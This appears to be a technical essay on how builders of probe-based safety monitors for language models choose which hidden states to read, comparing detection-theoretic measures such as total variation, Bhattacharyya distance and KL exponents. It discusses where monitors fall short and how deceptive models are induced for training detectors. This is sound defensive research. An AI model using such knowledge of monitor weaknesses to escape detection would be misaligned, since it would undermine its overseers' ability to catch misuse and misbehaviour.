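# Choosing which internal representations a safety monitor should read: detection-theoretic criteria and their limits

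## Probe monitors and the choice of what they read

A probe-based safety monitor is a small classifier that reads a large language model's internal activity as the model runs and raises an alarm when that activity resembles the harmful cases in the classifier's training data. Google already uses such monitors commercially to check whether users are asking Gemini, its main language model, for help with cyberattacks. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues, 2026) describes the experiments behind these probes.

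A language model produces far more internal numbers than a monitor can sensibly use, so the builder has to choose which ones to read. Detection theory, the branch of statistics concerned with telling signal from noise with as few errors as possible, offers several measures of how far apart two kinds of data are. In principle, the builder could use these to choose.

### From tokens to hidden states

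Nearly all current language models are transformers. A transformer splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and replaces each token with a vector, a list of numbers. The vectors then pass through a stack of layers. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) describes each layer as having two parts. An attention step moves information between tokens, so the vector for "it" can take in information from the noun twenty words earlier. A small neural network, the MLP, then processes each token's vector separately. Each part adds its output to the token's vector. After the last layer, the model turns the vectors into probabilities for the next token.

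Each step in the network adds to a token's vector, and the running total is called the residual stream. *Where Is Uncertainty Observed?* (2026) expresses the state after layer ℓ as the initial vector plus all the updates from layers 1 to ℓ. A token's state at one layer is called a hidden state, or activation.

A later layer can cancel earlier content by adding its negative, and Elhage and colleagues saw hints that some components do this. A signal may therefore be absent at layer 5, appear at layer 30 once attention has brought in information from the relevant words, and fade by layer 70.

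Llama-3.3-70B, an open model from Meta, has 80 layers and hidden states of 8,192 numbers each. A 1,000-token prompt produces 80,000 hidden states, or about 655 million numbers.

### From a hidden state to an alarm

The simplest monitor is a linear probe, which computes a score s = w·h + b from the hidden state h, where w is a vector with one weight for each coordinate of h, and b is a constant. The vector w defines a direction in the space of hidden states, and the score measures how far h lies along it. A sigmoid function usually maps the score into the range from 0 to 1. If the result exceeds a threshold, the monitor raises an alarm, and the operator can block the request, pass it to a classifier that uses more compute, or ask a person to review it.

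To train the probe, the builder runs the language model on labelled examples, stores the hidden states, and adjusts w and b until harmful examples score high and benign ones low. The language model does not change. The builder then sets the threshold, preferably using data not used in training.

Probes are attractive mainly because they require little extra computation. A separate classifier has to process the whole text again. *Cost-Effective Constitutional Classifiers via Representation Re-use* (Cunningham, Peng and colleagues) puts the extra computation at roughly 25% when one Anthropic model, Claude 3.5 Haiku, filters inputs for a larger one, Claude 3.5 Sonnet. A probe reuses hidden states that the model already computes to answer. *Detecting High-Stakes Interactions with Activation Probes* (McKenzie, Pawar and colleagues, 2025) estimates that its probes needed about a millionth of the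 computation of language-model monitors with comparable performance. This estimate applies only to an operator who already runs the monitored model and has access to its hidden states, not to a customer who sees only text.

The high-stakes study trained probes to detect conversations whose context suggests that the model's output could have substantial real-world consequences, such as requests for medical or investment advice. The training set had about 8,000 synthetic examples from OpenAI's GPT-4o. The researchers discarded examples that a simple word-counting classifier could sort too easily, since a probe trained on them might have learned little more than vocabulary. They tested the probes on six varied datasets, including medical transcripts, mental health posts and attempts to provoke harmful answers. The average AUROC was above 0.91. AUROC is the probability that a randomly chosen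 harmful case scores higher than a randomly chosen benign one, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect ranking.

### What the builder has to choose

McKenzie and colleagues read layer 31 of 80. They chose it by five-fold cross-validation on the synthetic data, training on four fifths of the examples, scoring the remaining fifth, and rotating. They made this choice in an earlier run, with an early probe design, and kept the layer for every design they tried later. In the version of the experiment they published, accuracy rose until layer 30 and then fell slowly. Cunningham and colleagues found that probe quality stayed high through the final layer of their model, while Kramár and colleagues simply took a layer from the middle of theirs. The best depth evidently varies with the model and the task.

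**Token position.** A monitor can read every token of the prompt or only the last one, which can carry information from everything before it. It can also read the last token of a question appended to the prompt, such as whether the text asks for dangerous biological information. Cunningham and colleagues tried this, reasoning that the question would encourage the model to collect the relevant information in one place. This takes more compute than an ordinary probe because the model has to process the extra tokens.

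**Pooling.** A monitor that reads many tokens has to reduce them to one score. The table lists the rules from these two studies.

| Pooling rule | Final score |
|---|---|
| Last token | Score of the last token alone |
| Mean | Average score over all tokens |
| Maximum | Highest score of any single token |
| Maximum of rolling means | Highest average over any run of, say, 40 consecutive tokens |
| Moving average | Highest value of a running average in which older tokens count for less and less |
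| Softmax | Weighted average in which high-scoring tokens count for more |
| Attention | Weighted average whose weights come from a second learned direction |

Results for the mean differed between the two studies. McKenzie and colleagues found that it was among the three best rules, along with softmax and attention, while the last token did consistently badly. Cunningham and colleagues, who were looking for requests about biological weapons, found that the mean did worse than the moving average, the appended question and the smallest dedicated classifier in their comparison. The difference is probably due to the targets. Whether a conversation is high-stakes depends on most of its words, whereas a dangerous request may fill only two lines of a long document, so averaging over the document weakens its signal.

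The default probe is linear. Builders also use small neural networks, which can draw curved boundaries between benign and harmful cases but have more parameters to fit.

These choices multiply. Eighty layers and the seven pooling rules in the table already make 560 candidates before anyone has varied the probe type.

### Monitoring as a test between two distributions

The choice of layer, position and pooling determines the representation, which is the function of the hidden states that the monitor reads. This representation has distribution P0 for benign cases and P1 for harmful cases. For each new case, the monitor runs a hypothesis test to decide whether the observed value x came from P0 or P1.

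The monitor's false-alarm rate (FPR) is the share of benign cases it flags, and its miss rate (FNR) is the share of harmful cases it passes. The detection rate (TPR) is one minus the miss rate. At a false-alarm rate of 1%, McKenzie and colleagues' best probe detected 43% of high-stakes cases, and the best language-model monitor detected 55%. For a service with a million benign conversations a day, that rate would produce 10,000 false alarms a day. The researchers concluded that neither the probes nor most of the alternatives were adequate on their own where a false alarm directly affects a user, and they recommended probes as a first filter.

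Either error is easy to abolish at the expense of the other, by flagging everything or nothing. The useful problem is to find the rule with the fewest misses among all rules that respect a given limit on false alarms. Jerzy Neyman and Egon Pearson solved it in 1933. Their solution uses the likelihood ratio, L(x) = p1(x)/p0(x), which is how many times more probable the observation x is under P1 than under P0. The Neyman–Pearson lemma, as Mao (2022), in *Hypothesis Testing*, presents it, establishes that the best rule is to flag x whenever L(x) exceeds a constant c, with c set so that the false-alarm rate just reaches the limit. (If many observations have a ratio of exactly c, the rule flags a random fraction of them.)

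*The Shadow Price of Power* (2009), a short teaching note, explains the lemma by treating the limit on false alarms as a budget. Suppose that a representation can take only three values, A, B and C. Benign cases produce A 90% of the time, B 9% and C 1%. Harmful cases produce A 30% of the time, B 40% and C 30%. Flagging C adds 30 percentage points of detection and one point of false alarms. Flagging B adds 40 points of detection but nine points of false alarms, or about 4.4 points of detection for each point of false alarms. With a limit of 1%, the builder should flag C alone and catch 30% of harmful cases. With a limit of 10%, the builder can flag B as well, and detection rises to 70%. The likelihood ratio of a value is the detection gained per point of false alarms, so the best rule flags the values with the highest ratios first until it reaches the limit.

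The proof makes the same comparison for all values at once. Wherever a rival rule that respects the limit differs from the likelihood-ratio rule, it either passes an x at which p1 is larger than c·p0 or flags one at which p1 is smaller. Summed over all x, the likelihood-ratio rule's advantage in detection is therefore at least c times its false-alarm rate minus the rival's. The likelihood-ratio rule's false-alarm rate equals the limit and the rival's cannot exceed it, so the rival cannot have a higher detection rate.

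The lemma implies that a linear probe is the best possible detector when P0 and P1 are Gaussian distributions with different centres and the same spread in every direction. Mao shows that the likelihood ratio in this case depends on x only through a weighted sum of its coordinates, which a linear probe can compute. At a given false-alarm rate α, the probe's miss rate depends only on d, the distance between the centres in standard deviations. Aksoy, Bhattacharjee and Jung (2026), in *Implicit Hypothesis Testing and Divergence Preservation in Neural Network Representations*, give this miss rate as Φ(Φ⁻¹(1−α) − d), where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. At a 1% false-alarm rate, the detection rate is about 9% for a distance of 1, 37% for 2, and 75% for 3. If hidden states behaved like this at every layer, a builder could measure d for each layer and choose the layer with the largest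 value, which would be the best layer for every false-alarm limit.

The distributions of real hidden states are unknown, and Aksoy and colleagues note that estimating densities directly in many dimensions is inefficient and unstable. In practice, a trained classifier approximates the likelihood ratio, perhaps poorly. The lemma also assumes that P0 and P1 are fixed distributions, while the harmful traffic that a service receives is a mixture that changes with its users. Most importantly, the lemma identifies the best rule for a given representation but does not determine which representation to use.

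### Misuse, misbehaviour and the source of the labels

P0 and P1 depend on what the builder counts as harmful. The two broad kinds of target are misuse in the user's request, such as asking for working attack code, and misbehaviour in the model's own conduct, such as lying to the user or sabotaging a task. The high-stakes target is strictly neither, but as with misuse, a reader can judge it from the text of the conversation.

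This makes labels for misuse fairly easy to get and to check. The category is fuzzy, but agreement between labelers gives a measure of how fuzzy it is. McKenzie, Pawar and colleagues report that human annotators agreed with GPT-4o's labels 86.7% of the time and with one another 77.6% of the time.

Misbehaviour is harder to label because a transcript may contain a false statement without revealing whether the model was mistaken or deceptive. Smith, Chughtai and Nanda (2025), in *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs*, argue that researchers currently lack the examples they need, ones they can confidently label as deceptive or honest. Models also rarely deceive spontaneously, so researchers induce deception. *Did you lie?* (2026) uses models instructed to lie about facts they know and models fine-tuned to deceive. Even so, the researchers had to drop one fine-tuned model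 because it did not lie consistently enough to supply training data. *Telling FIBS* (2026) assembles 163,016 transcripts and reports that only 0.74% of the labels are wrong, measured against the judgments of another language model, Claude Fable 5. However, almost all of the models studied had produced none of those transcripts themselves.

For misbehaviour, P1 usually comes from the hidden states of a model that is lying on instruction or reading about a lie, as a substitute for those of a model that deceives unprompted. Any measure of the distance between P0 and P1 is then based on that substitute. It also picks up accidental differences between the two samples. Even after the filtering for telltale words, McKenzie and colleagues found that their probe classified a message about collecting a food delivery through emergency exit doors as high-stakes, but no longer did so when they deleted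 the word "emergency".

### The question and the rival method

Suppose a builder has a list of candidate representations and labelled samples of benign and harmful cases for each. The builder wants to know whether a number computed from P0 and P1 can rank the candidates before anyone builds and tests a full monitor. The ranking succeeds only if it matches the order of the detection rates that the finished monitors would reach at the false-alarm rate the operator can tolerate. A probe is only part of a finished monitor, which Gao (2026) describes in *From Probe Scores to Alarm Policies* as a score, an aggregation rule and a threshold.

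With mean pooling, the builder can average the hidden states and compare P0 with P1 before training a probe. Maximum and attention pooling select or weight tokens using the probe's trained weights, so there is no pooled representation to compare until the probe has been trained.

The alternative is to train a probe at every layer and compare scores on held-out data. *Confidence Without Cause* (2026), a study of shortcuts in physics questions, does this for the 28 layers of Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a small open model. The probes' AUROC rises after layer 14 and peaks at 0.760 at layer 18, compared with 0.651 for a classifier that uses only the words of the prompt.

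A separability measure saves little effort over training a probe on each layer and comparing held-out scores. Linear probes are quick to train once the hidden states are stored, and both methods need the same labelled examples. The measure therefore has to provide something that held-out scores don't, such as a limit on what any detector could achieve with a given layer, or a forecast of what happens when the monitor reads many tokens. It could also improve on held-out AUROC as a guide to the finished monitor's performance, since AUROC is imperfect. On the high-stakes data, Gao's monitor, which used hidden states and features of the visible text, reached an AUROC of 0.957 but detected only 64% of the high-stakes cases when its threshold was set for 5% false alarms.

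## Overlap measures and the error of a single decision

A held-out score describes only one probe, so a builder who wants to reject a layer needs a limit on how well any detector reading that layer can perform. Total variation gives that limit exactly for a single decision about a single observation. However, it is hard to compute, and the usual substitute, the Bhattacharyya coefficient, can rank two representations in the wrong order.

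### The limit on any detector

The total variation distance (TV) between P0 and P1 is the largest difference between the probabilities that they give to any one event. One such event is that the monitor raises an alarm. Its probability is the detection rate under P1 and the false-alarm rate under P0, so the detection rate cannot exceed the false-alarm rate by more than TV:

TPR ≤ FPR + TV

Cao, Deng and Kersting (2026), in *Blind to What They Can Fix*, apply this bound to the checks that AI agents write into their own programs. The bound holds for any alarm that depends only on the representation, so a larger probe or more training data cannot beat it.

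Balanced accuracy is the average of the detection rate and the share of benign cases that the monitor passes. It equals ½ + ½(TPR − FPR), so it cannot exceed ½ + ½TV. The likelihood-ratio test with a constant of 1, which flags x whenever p1(x) is larger than p0(x), reaches this limit because each value it flags adds more to the detection rate than to the false-alarm rate, and no value it passes would. Xu (2026), in *The Oversight Gap*, proves the limit for monitors of language models. The proof also covers monitors that decide partly at random, because their accuracy is an average over fixed rules.

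In the earlier three-value example, harmful cases are more likely than benign ones to produce B (40% against 9%) and C (30% against 1%). The two differences add up to a TV of 0.60, so the highest possible balanced accuracy is 80%, which a monitor reaches by flagging B and C.

At other false-alarm rates, the first inequality can be very loose. With false alarms limited to 1%, it caps the detection rate at 61% in this example, but the best rule detects only 30%. For two Gaussians with the same spread and centres two standard deviations apart, the cap is 69% and the best rule detects 37%. A low TV is therefore a good reason to reject a representation, but a monitor that reads a representation with a high TV may still perform poorly at the false-alarm rate an operator can tolerate.

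A particular monitor may also fall far below the limit. Xu built conversations in which a user asks for a personal detail and the assistant states either the user's own or another customer's. In a chosen fraction of the leaks, the value was of the wrong type, such as a blood group in place of a delivery address. In the rest, nothing in the conversation distinguished a leak from a correct answer, so TV equaled the chosen fraction. When TV was 0, nine language models acting as monitors scored at chance, as any monitor would. When it was 1, a 20-line program scored 100%, but the models averaged 60.9%. Instructing the models to check whether the value was of the right kind closed 61% of the shortfall, so most of it was not due to a lack of ability. These monitors read text, but a probe can fail to use information in the same way. Xu also defines a version of TV restricted to the rules that a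 given class of monitors can express.

Balanced accuracy weights harmful and benign cases equally, as if they were equally common, and the lowest possible error rate in that case is (1 − TV)/2. Nielsen (2014), in *Generalized Bhattacharyya and Chernoff upper bounds on Bayes error using quasi-arithmetic means*, gives the lowest error rate for any mix of cases as the integral of the smaller of w0·p0 and w1·p1, where the priors w0 and w1 are the proportions of benign and harmful cases. Real traffic is mostly benign, which greatly changes the best rule. If 1% of cases are harmful, the rule with the fewest errors in the three-value example flags nothing, because even C is only 30 times more probable under P1 and would have to be more than 99 times more probable to justify an alarm. Equal weighting is still reasonable if a miss is about 99 times as bad as a false alarm, because the severity of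 a miss then offsets the rarity of harmful cases.

### Why total variation is hard to compute

The total variation distance (TV) is half the integral of |p1 − p0|. To calculate it, we find the region where p1 is larger than p0, then compute that region's probability under each distribution. For Gaussians with the same covariance, the region's boundary is flat and TV is 2Φ(d/2) − 1, where d is the distance between the centres in standard deviations. For other Gaussians, the boundary is curved. *The total variation distance between high-dimensional Gaussians with the same mean* (2018) states that no closed formula is known in general, and gives upper and lower bounds that differ by a constant factor.

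TV is hard to compute exactly even when the coordinates are independent. Suppose that each coordinate is a coin flip that lands heads with probability 0.5 in benign cases and 0.6 in harmful ones. TV is 0.10 for one flip and 0.11 for two. If the probabilities are 0 and 0.1 instead, TV is again 0.10 for one flip but 0.19 for two. The TV of each coordinate therefore doesn't determine the TV of the whole state, and the obvious method has to go through every combination of values. A hidden state with 8,192 on/off coordinates would have 2^8,192 combinations. Bhattacharyya, Gayen and Meel (2024), in *Total Variation Distance for Product Distributions is #P-Complete*, prove that the exact calculation is as hard as any problem in #P, a class that includes counting all the solutions to a logical puzzle. KL divergence and several related measures have efficient algorithms in the same setting.

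This hardness applies to computing exact values. *A simple polynomial-time approximation algorithm for the total variation distance* (2022) gives an efficient approximation for distributions with independent coordinates, and *Linear time approximation of the TV distance between product distributions* (2026) reduces the running time to linear. *Approximating the Total Variation Distance between Gaussians* (2025) covers Gaussian distributions. Random sampling also works when the two distributions are far apart, as they should be in any representation that is useful for monitoring.

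All of these methods assume known distributions, but a builder has only samples of hidden states. A measure with a simple formula based on means and covariances is attractive because the builder can estimate those from the samples.

### The Bhattacharyya coefficient

The Bhattacharyya coefficient ρ is the integral of √(p0·p1). It is 1 if the distributions are identical and 0 if they never overlap. The Bhattacharyya distance is −ln ρ and runs from 0 to infinity. It violates the triangle inequality, so it is not a true distance. It also differs from the distance that the statistician A. Bhattacharyya originally proposed (Encyclopedia of Mathematics, *Bhattacharyya distance*). When coordinates are independent, their coefficients multiply and their distances add, which is why ρ avoids the problem with the coin flips.

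The coefficient gives an upper bound on the equal-prior error. Hellman and Raviv (1970), in *Probability of Error, Equivocation, and the Chernoff Bound*, prove it in a few lines. The smaller of two non-negative numbers is never larger than the square root of their product, since the square root lies between the two. The lowest possible error is half the integral of the smaller of p0 and p1. Replacing the smaller density with √(p0·p1) can only increase the integral, so

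error ≤ ρ/2

There is also a lower bound, which Jolad, Roman and colleagues (2012), in *A New Family of Bounded Divergence Measures and Application to Signal Detection*, attribute to the electrical engineer Thomas Kailath:

error ≥ (1 − √(1 − ρ²))/2

The bound follows from the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality. At each point, p0·p1 is the smaller density times the larger one. The smaller density integrates to 1 − TV and the larger to 1 + TV, so ρ is at most √((1 − TV)(1 + TV)) = √(1 − TV²). TV is therefore at most √(1 − ρ²), and substituting this into (1 − TV)/2 gives the bound.

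In the three-value example, ρ is about 0.76. The bounds place the error between 0.18 and 0.38, and the true value is 0.20.

The upper bound is often loose. Chernoff's version tightens it by replacing √(p0·p1) with p0^α · p1^(1 − α) and choosing the α that gives the smallest integral. Nielsen notes that there is generally no closed formula for the best α, so ½ is the simpler choice. *On unsupervised projections and second order signals* (2022) also recommends the Bhattacharyya bound as a convenient measure of overlap, but describes it as "not always very tight".

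### Gaussian representations

Suppose that P0 and P1 are Gaussian with means μ0 and μ1 and covariance matrices Σ0 and Σ1. Let Δ be μ1 − μ0, and let Σ be the average of the two covariance matrices. The Bhattacharyya distance is then

−ln ρ = ⅛ Δᵀ Σ⁻¹ Δ + ½ ln( |Σ| / √(|Σ0|·|Σ1|) )

where the vertical bars denote determinants. (Nielsen's printed formula omits the inverse on Σ in the first term.)

The first term is one eighth of the squared Mahalanobis distance between the means. This distance is measured in units of the data's spread, so a shift counts for more in directions where the data vary little. The second term depends only on the covariances. It is 0 when they are equal and positive otherwise, even if the means are the same.

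The two terms have very different implications for a linear probe. Suppose that, in one dimension, both classes are centred on 0, but the standard deviation is 1 for benign cases and 3 for harmful cases. The best rule flags values far from 0 on either side and has an error of 0.26. A linear probe has one threshold, so it can flag only one side, and its error is 0.38.

In thousands of dimensions, the discrepancy can be large. Suppose 8,192 independent coordinates each have the same mean for harmful and harmless cases, but a 5% larger spread for harmful ones. Each coordinate adds only about 0.0006 to the Bhattacharyya distance, but the total is 4.9, ρ is below 0.01, and the best possible detector errs less than 0.4% of the time. A linear probe in any direction can reach a balanced accuracy of only 50.6%. A builder who intends to use a linear probe should therefore compute the two terms separately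 and be suspicious of a layer that scores well mainly on the second, which measures differences in spread.

When the covariances are equal, only the first term remains, and the Bhattacharyya distance is d²/8, where d is the Mahalanobis distance. The true error is Φ(−d/2). A layer with d = 2 has an error of 0.159, with bounds of 0.10 and 0.30. A second layer with d = 2.5 has an error of 0.106, with bounds of 0.06 and 0.23. The second layer is clearly better, but the bounds alone cannot establish this because the intervals overlap. For a layer's upper bound to fall below the first layer's lower bound, its d would have to be about 3.6, which corresponds to a true error below 0.04.

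The coefficient ranks these two layers correctly because ρ and the error both fall as d rises. This depends on the assumption of equal covariances, and a builder who accepts that assumption can calculate the exact error from d instead. Under the same assumption, maximising the Bhattacharyya distance over directions gives Fisher's linear discriminant, a standard linear classifier.

### Less overlap with more error

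Without such an assumption, a representation with less overlap can have a higher error. Suppose Representation A reveals the class perfectly half the time and otherwise takes a blank value that is equally likely for both classes. The blanks are the only overlap, so ρ is 0.5. A monitor has to guess on the blanks and gets half of them wrong, so its error is 0.25. Representation B is a binary signal that is wrong 20% of the time for either class. Its ρ is 2√(0.8 × 0.2), or 0.8, but its error is only 0.20.

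| Representation | ρ | Lower bound | Lowest possible error | Upper bound |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gaussians, equal covariance, d = 2 | 0.61 | 0.10 | 0.159 | 0.30 |
| Gaussians, equal covariance, d = 2.5 | 0.46 | 0.06 | 0.106 | 0.23 |
| Gaussians, same centre, spreads 1 and 3 | 0.77 | 0.18 | 0.26 | 0.39 |
| Representation A | 0.50 | 0.07 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| Representation B | 0.80 | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.40 |

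Representation A's error equals its upper bound and Representation B's equals its lower bound, so neither bound can be tightened using ρ alone. The square root in ρ causes the reversal. It makes observations that identify the class with certainty lower ρ a lot, whereas the equal-prior error depends only on which class is more likely at each observation and by how much.

Switching to another measure of the same general kind would not solve the problem. In *On surrogate loss functions and f-divergences*, Nguyen, Wainwright and Jordan (2009) study the joint choice of a classifier and a "quantizer", a rule that compresses the data before classification. Choosing a representation for a probe is a problem of this type. They consider f-divergences, a large family of measures that average a convex function of the likelihood ratio. The family includes TV, KL divergence and the Bhattacharyya coefficient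 (with its sign reversed). They prove that, with the priors built into the two distributions, only TV and trivial variants of it always rank representations by their error. *Multiclass Classification, Information, Divergence, and Surrogate Risk* (2016) extends their results to more than two classes, as in a monitor that sorts misuse by type.

The theorem also matters to builders who never compute a divergence, because each loss function used to train classifiers corresponds to an f-divergence. Nguyen and colleagues show that the logistic loss, the usual choice for linear probes, does not correspond to TV. The best possible classifier for each representation has a logistic loss of 0.35 on Representation A and 0.50 on Representation B. Choosing the layer with the lowest held-out logistic loss would therefore select Representation A, as would choosing by ρ, while comparing held-out error rates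 would select Representation B.

Whether that is the better choice depends on how many false alarms the operator can accept. At a false-alarm rate of 1%, a monitor that reads Representation A can flag every case that is certainly harmful and a few of the blanks, so it detects 51% of harmful cases. With Representation B, it can flag only a random twentieth of the positive signals, so it detects 4%. In this example, ρ is a poor guide to the equal-prior error, but it happens to favour Representation A, which detects more harmful cases when the false-alarm limit is low.

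### The guarantee that survives

If one of any two representations has the larger Bhattacharyya distance, its lowest possible error is smaller for at least one mix of benign and harmful cases. The proof, which Jolad and colleagues adapt from Kailath, is by contradiction and uses a theorem of David Blackwell. Suppose the representation with the larger distance, and therefore the smaller ρ, had a lowest possible error at least as large as the other's for every mix. By Blackwell's theorem, every concave function of the likelihood ratio would then have an average under P0 at least as large for this representation as for the other. The square root is concave, and its average under P0 is ρ. This representation's ρ would therefore be at least as large as the other's, but it was the smaller of the two.

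Which of the two representations above has the lower error depends on the share π of cases that are harmful. If π is below one half, the best rule for Representation A treats blanks as benign and has an error of π/2. Representation B's error is 0.20, or π if that is smaller, since the monitor can ignore the signal and flag nothing. Representation A is therefore better when fewer than 40% of cases are harmful and, by symmetry, when more than 60% are. Representation B is better in between.

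Here the favourable mixes include the one that a service is likely to meet, but the theorem guarantees only that some favourable mix exists. Nguyen and colleagues observe that a guarantee for some priors gives no guidance for a particular one. One representation is certain to be at least as good as another for every mix only if it scores at least as high on every f-divergence. Many pairs, including this one, do not meet that condition.

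### Kailath's case for the Bhattacharyya distance

Designers of radar and communication systems faced a similar choice long before language models. They had to choose signals that the receiver could tell apart in noise, and the error probability was often too difficult to minimise directly. Many instead maximised the "divergence", the sum of the KL divergences in the two directions. (KL divergence has a separate use as the rate at which errors fall over many observations.) *Signal selection in communication and radar systems* (Grettenberg, 1963) showed that this method has the same kind of guarantee, since the signals with the greatest divergence have a lower error probability than any others for some mix of messages.

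Kailath (1967), in *The Divergence and Bhattacharyya Distance Measures in Signal Selection*, argued for replacing the divergence with the Bhattacharyya distance. He found it often easier to evaluate, and in the problems he had worked, its results were at least as good as the divergence's and often better. These engineering problems don't prove that it is better for all distributions, but there are clear reasons for its advantage.

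The divergence is infinite whenever one class can produce a value that the other never does, however rarely this happens. A version of Representation A that reveals the class only 1% of the time has an error of 0.495, barely better than guessing, but its infinite divergence would rank it above Representation B. Its ρ of 0.99 correctly ranks it below. Jolad and colleagues mention that zeros in measured distributions cause trouble in numerical work. A few empty bins in a histogram of probe scores are enough to cause this problem.

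The divergence between Gaussians is finite, but it still has the bias. If their covariances are equal, the divergence is d² and the Bhattacharyya distance is d²/8, so both give the same ranking. The measures can disagree when the spreads differ. The two Gaussians with the same centre and spreads of 1 and 3 have a divergence of 3.56 and an error of 0.26. Two Gaussians with equal spreads and a d of 1.8 have a smaller divergence, 3.24, but also a smaller error, 0.18. The divergence is larger for the first pair because the wider distribution occasionally produces values that are extremely improbable under the narrower one. The Bhattacharyya distance ranks the pairs correctly, at 0.26 for the first and 0.41 for the second.

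## Stein exponents and repeated observations

Total variation and the Bhattacharyya coefficient limit how accurate a decision from one observation can be. A monitor often has many observations, such as hundreds of tokens in a conversation or dozens of requests from one account. When the observations are independent, the monitor's error probability falls exponentially with their number, at a rate that depends only on P0 and P1. A builder could therefore rank representations by this rate. The ranking is useful if the observations are independent and there are more than a handful, but tokens usually aren't independent.

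### The Chernoff–Stein lemma

The speed is a KL divergence. The KL divergence D(P‖Q) is the average of ln(p(x)/q(x)) when x comes from P, measured in nats because the logarithm is natural. It generally differs from D(Q‖P).

Suppose that n independent observations all come from P0 or all come from P1, and that the operator limits false alarms to a fixed level, such as 1%. By the Chernoff–Stein lemma, the lowest possible miss rate falls like

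exp(−n·D(P0‖P1))

Minus the logarithm of the miss rate, divided by n, tends to D(P0‖P1) as n grows. This exponent is the same whether the operator allows 1% or 10% false alarms.

In the first half of the proof, the monitor averages ln(p0/p1) over the n observations and passes the case if the average is at least D(P0‖P1) − ε, for some small ε > 0. In benign cases, the law of large numbers brings the average close to D(P0‖P1), so the false-alarm rate drops below any fixed level as n grows. Every sequence that the monitor passes is at least exp(n(D(P0‖P1) − ε)) times as probable under P0 as under P1. The P0 probabilities of these sequences add up to at most 1, so the miss rate, which is the sum of their P1 probabilities, is at most exp(−n(D(P0‖P1) − ε)).

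The second half shows that no rule does better. A rule with a 1% false-alarm rate must pass 99% of benign cases. In nearly all of these, the average of ln(p0/p1) is below D(P0‖P1) + ε, so each sequence's probability under P1 is at least exp(−n(D(P0‖P1) + ε)) times its probability under P0. The rule's miss rate on harmful cases is therefore at least that factor times a number slightly below 0.99.

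If the operator fixes the miss rate instead, the false-alarm rate falls like exp(−n·D(P1‖P0)), by the same argument with the distributions swapped. Lecture notes from the Toyota Technological Institute at Chicago derive this exponent by gradually moving the boundary of the flagged region towards P1.

The distribution whose error rate the operator fixes comes first in the divergence, as in the lemma in MIT OpenCourseWare's information theory notes, but the order is easy to get wrong. A table in TU Berlin's *Error Exponents and the KL Divergence* reverses it, giving D(f1‖f0) as the exponent for misses when the false-alarm rate is fixed. *Applications to Error Probability Analysis*, on the same site, correctly gives D(P0‖P1).

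### Why the direction matters

For two Gaussians in one dimension,

D(P0‖P1) = ln(σ1/σ0) + (σ0² + (μ1 − μ0)²)/(2σ1²) − ½

Suppose a probe's scores at one layer follow P0 = N(0,1) in benign cases and P1 = N(2,9) in harmful ones, where the second number is the variance. Then D(P0‖P1) = 1.10 + 0.28 − 0.50 = 0.88 nats. D(P1‖P0) is 4.90 nats, more than five times as large.

Sanov's theorem explains the difference. Oechtering's *Infotheory for Statistics and Learning* states that n observations from Q have the same make-up as a typical sample from P with probability of about exp(−n·D(P‖Q)). A miss requires harmful data to look benign, which happens fairly easily here because the harmful scores are spread so widely that many fall among the benign ones. A false alarm requires benign data to look harmful, with scores such as 5 or 8 that are almost impossible under N(0,1).

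This "wide" layer can be compared with a "narrow" one, where benign scores again follow N(0,1) but harmful scores follow N(2,1). The narrow layer's divergence is 2 nats in both directions. The narrow layer is therefore better by D(P0‖P1), and the wide one is better by D(P1‖P0).

The right exponent depends on which error rate the operator fixes. If the operator sets a false-alarm limit of 1% and wants as few misses as possible, the exponent is D(P0‖P1), even though the limit is strict. D(P1‖P0) applies when the operator wants as few false alarms as possible while catching a fixed share of harmful cases. A service with heavy traffic is often in this second position, because even a 1% limit would allow too many false alarms.

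By a rule of thumb in the MIT OpenCourseWare notes, the number of observations needed is the logarithm of one over the target error, divided by the divergence. At the wide layer, a false-alarm rate of one in a million requires about 13.8/4.90, or three, observations if the operator accepts missing half of the harmful cases. Reducing the miss rate to one in a million at a fixed false-alarm rate requires 13.8/0.88, or about 16.

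### When both errors count

The lemma lets one error shrink while the other stays put. If the operator wants both to shrink, the relevant exponent is the Chernoff information,

C(P0, P1) = max over s between 0 and 1 of −ln ∫ p0(x)^s · p1(x)^(1 − s) dx

The lowest possible average error falls like exp(−n·C). The proportions of benign and harmful cases affect the error at any given n, but the exponent is the same "regardless of the prior" (MIT OpenCourseWare).

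Setting s to ½ in the formula gives the Bhattacharyya distance, so the Chernoff information is at least as large as that distance. It is also at most twice as large. Tang and Han (2026) prove this upper bound in *Mutual Information Constrained Chernoff Bottleneck*, using the fact that the logarithm of the integral is a convex function of s and is zero at both ends. A builder who knows the Bhattacharyya distance therefore knows the exponent to within a factor of two. The Chernoff information is also no larger than either KL divergence.

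| Scores | D(P0‖P1) | D(P1‖P0) | Chernoff information | Bhattacharyya distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wide layer: N(0,1) and N(2,9) | 0.88 | 4.90 | 0.41 | 0.36 |
| Narrow layer: N(0,1) and N(2,1) | 2.00 | 2.00 | 0.50 | 0.50 |

For Gaussians with equal spreads, the Chernoff information equals the Bhattacharyya distance and is a quarter of the KL divergence. It is smaller because the monitor has to put its threshold halfway between the two centres, while in the Stein setting the threshold can stay close to the centre of the class whose error is fixed.

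The Bhattacharyya distance is a better guide to error with many observations than with one. With equal priors and a single observation, Representation A (blank half the time) has an error of 0.25 and Representation B (wrong 20% of the time) has an error of 0.20, even though A has the smaller overlap. With two independent observations, A's error falls to 0.125, while B's stays at 0.20 because the monitor can only guess when the two signals disagree. With three, the errors are 0.06 for A and 0.10 for B. The Chernoff information is 0.69 nats for A and 0.22 for B, so it ranks them correctly from the second observation onwards.

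Representation A's KL divergence is infinite, which here means that a monitor with a 1% false-alarm limit misses nothing once n reaches 7. At that point, fewer than 1% of benign cases produce only blanks, so the monitor can flag all-blank cases too. With the version that reveals the class only 1% of the time, the monitor would need 459 observations to miss nothing.

### Choosing a representation by its exponent

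Tang and Han use the Chernoff information to design a representation. Their method, the Chernoff bottleneck, compresses each observation separately and maximizes the Chernoff information of the compressed version, subject to a limit on how much information it keeps about the original. The best compressions group values with similar likelihood ratios, with some randomness at the edges of the groups. Merging values with exactly the same ratio does not reduce the Chernoff information.

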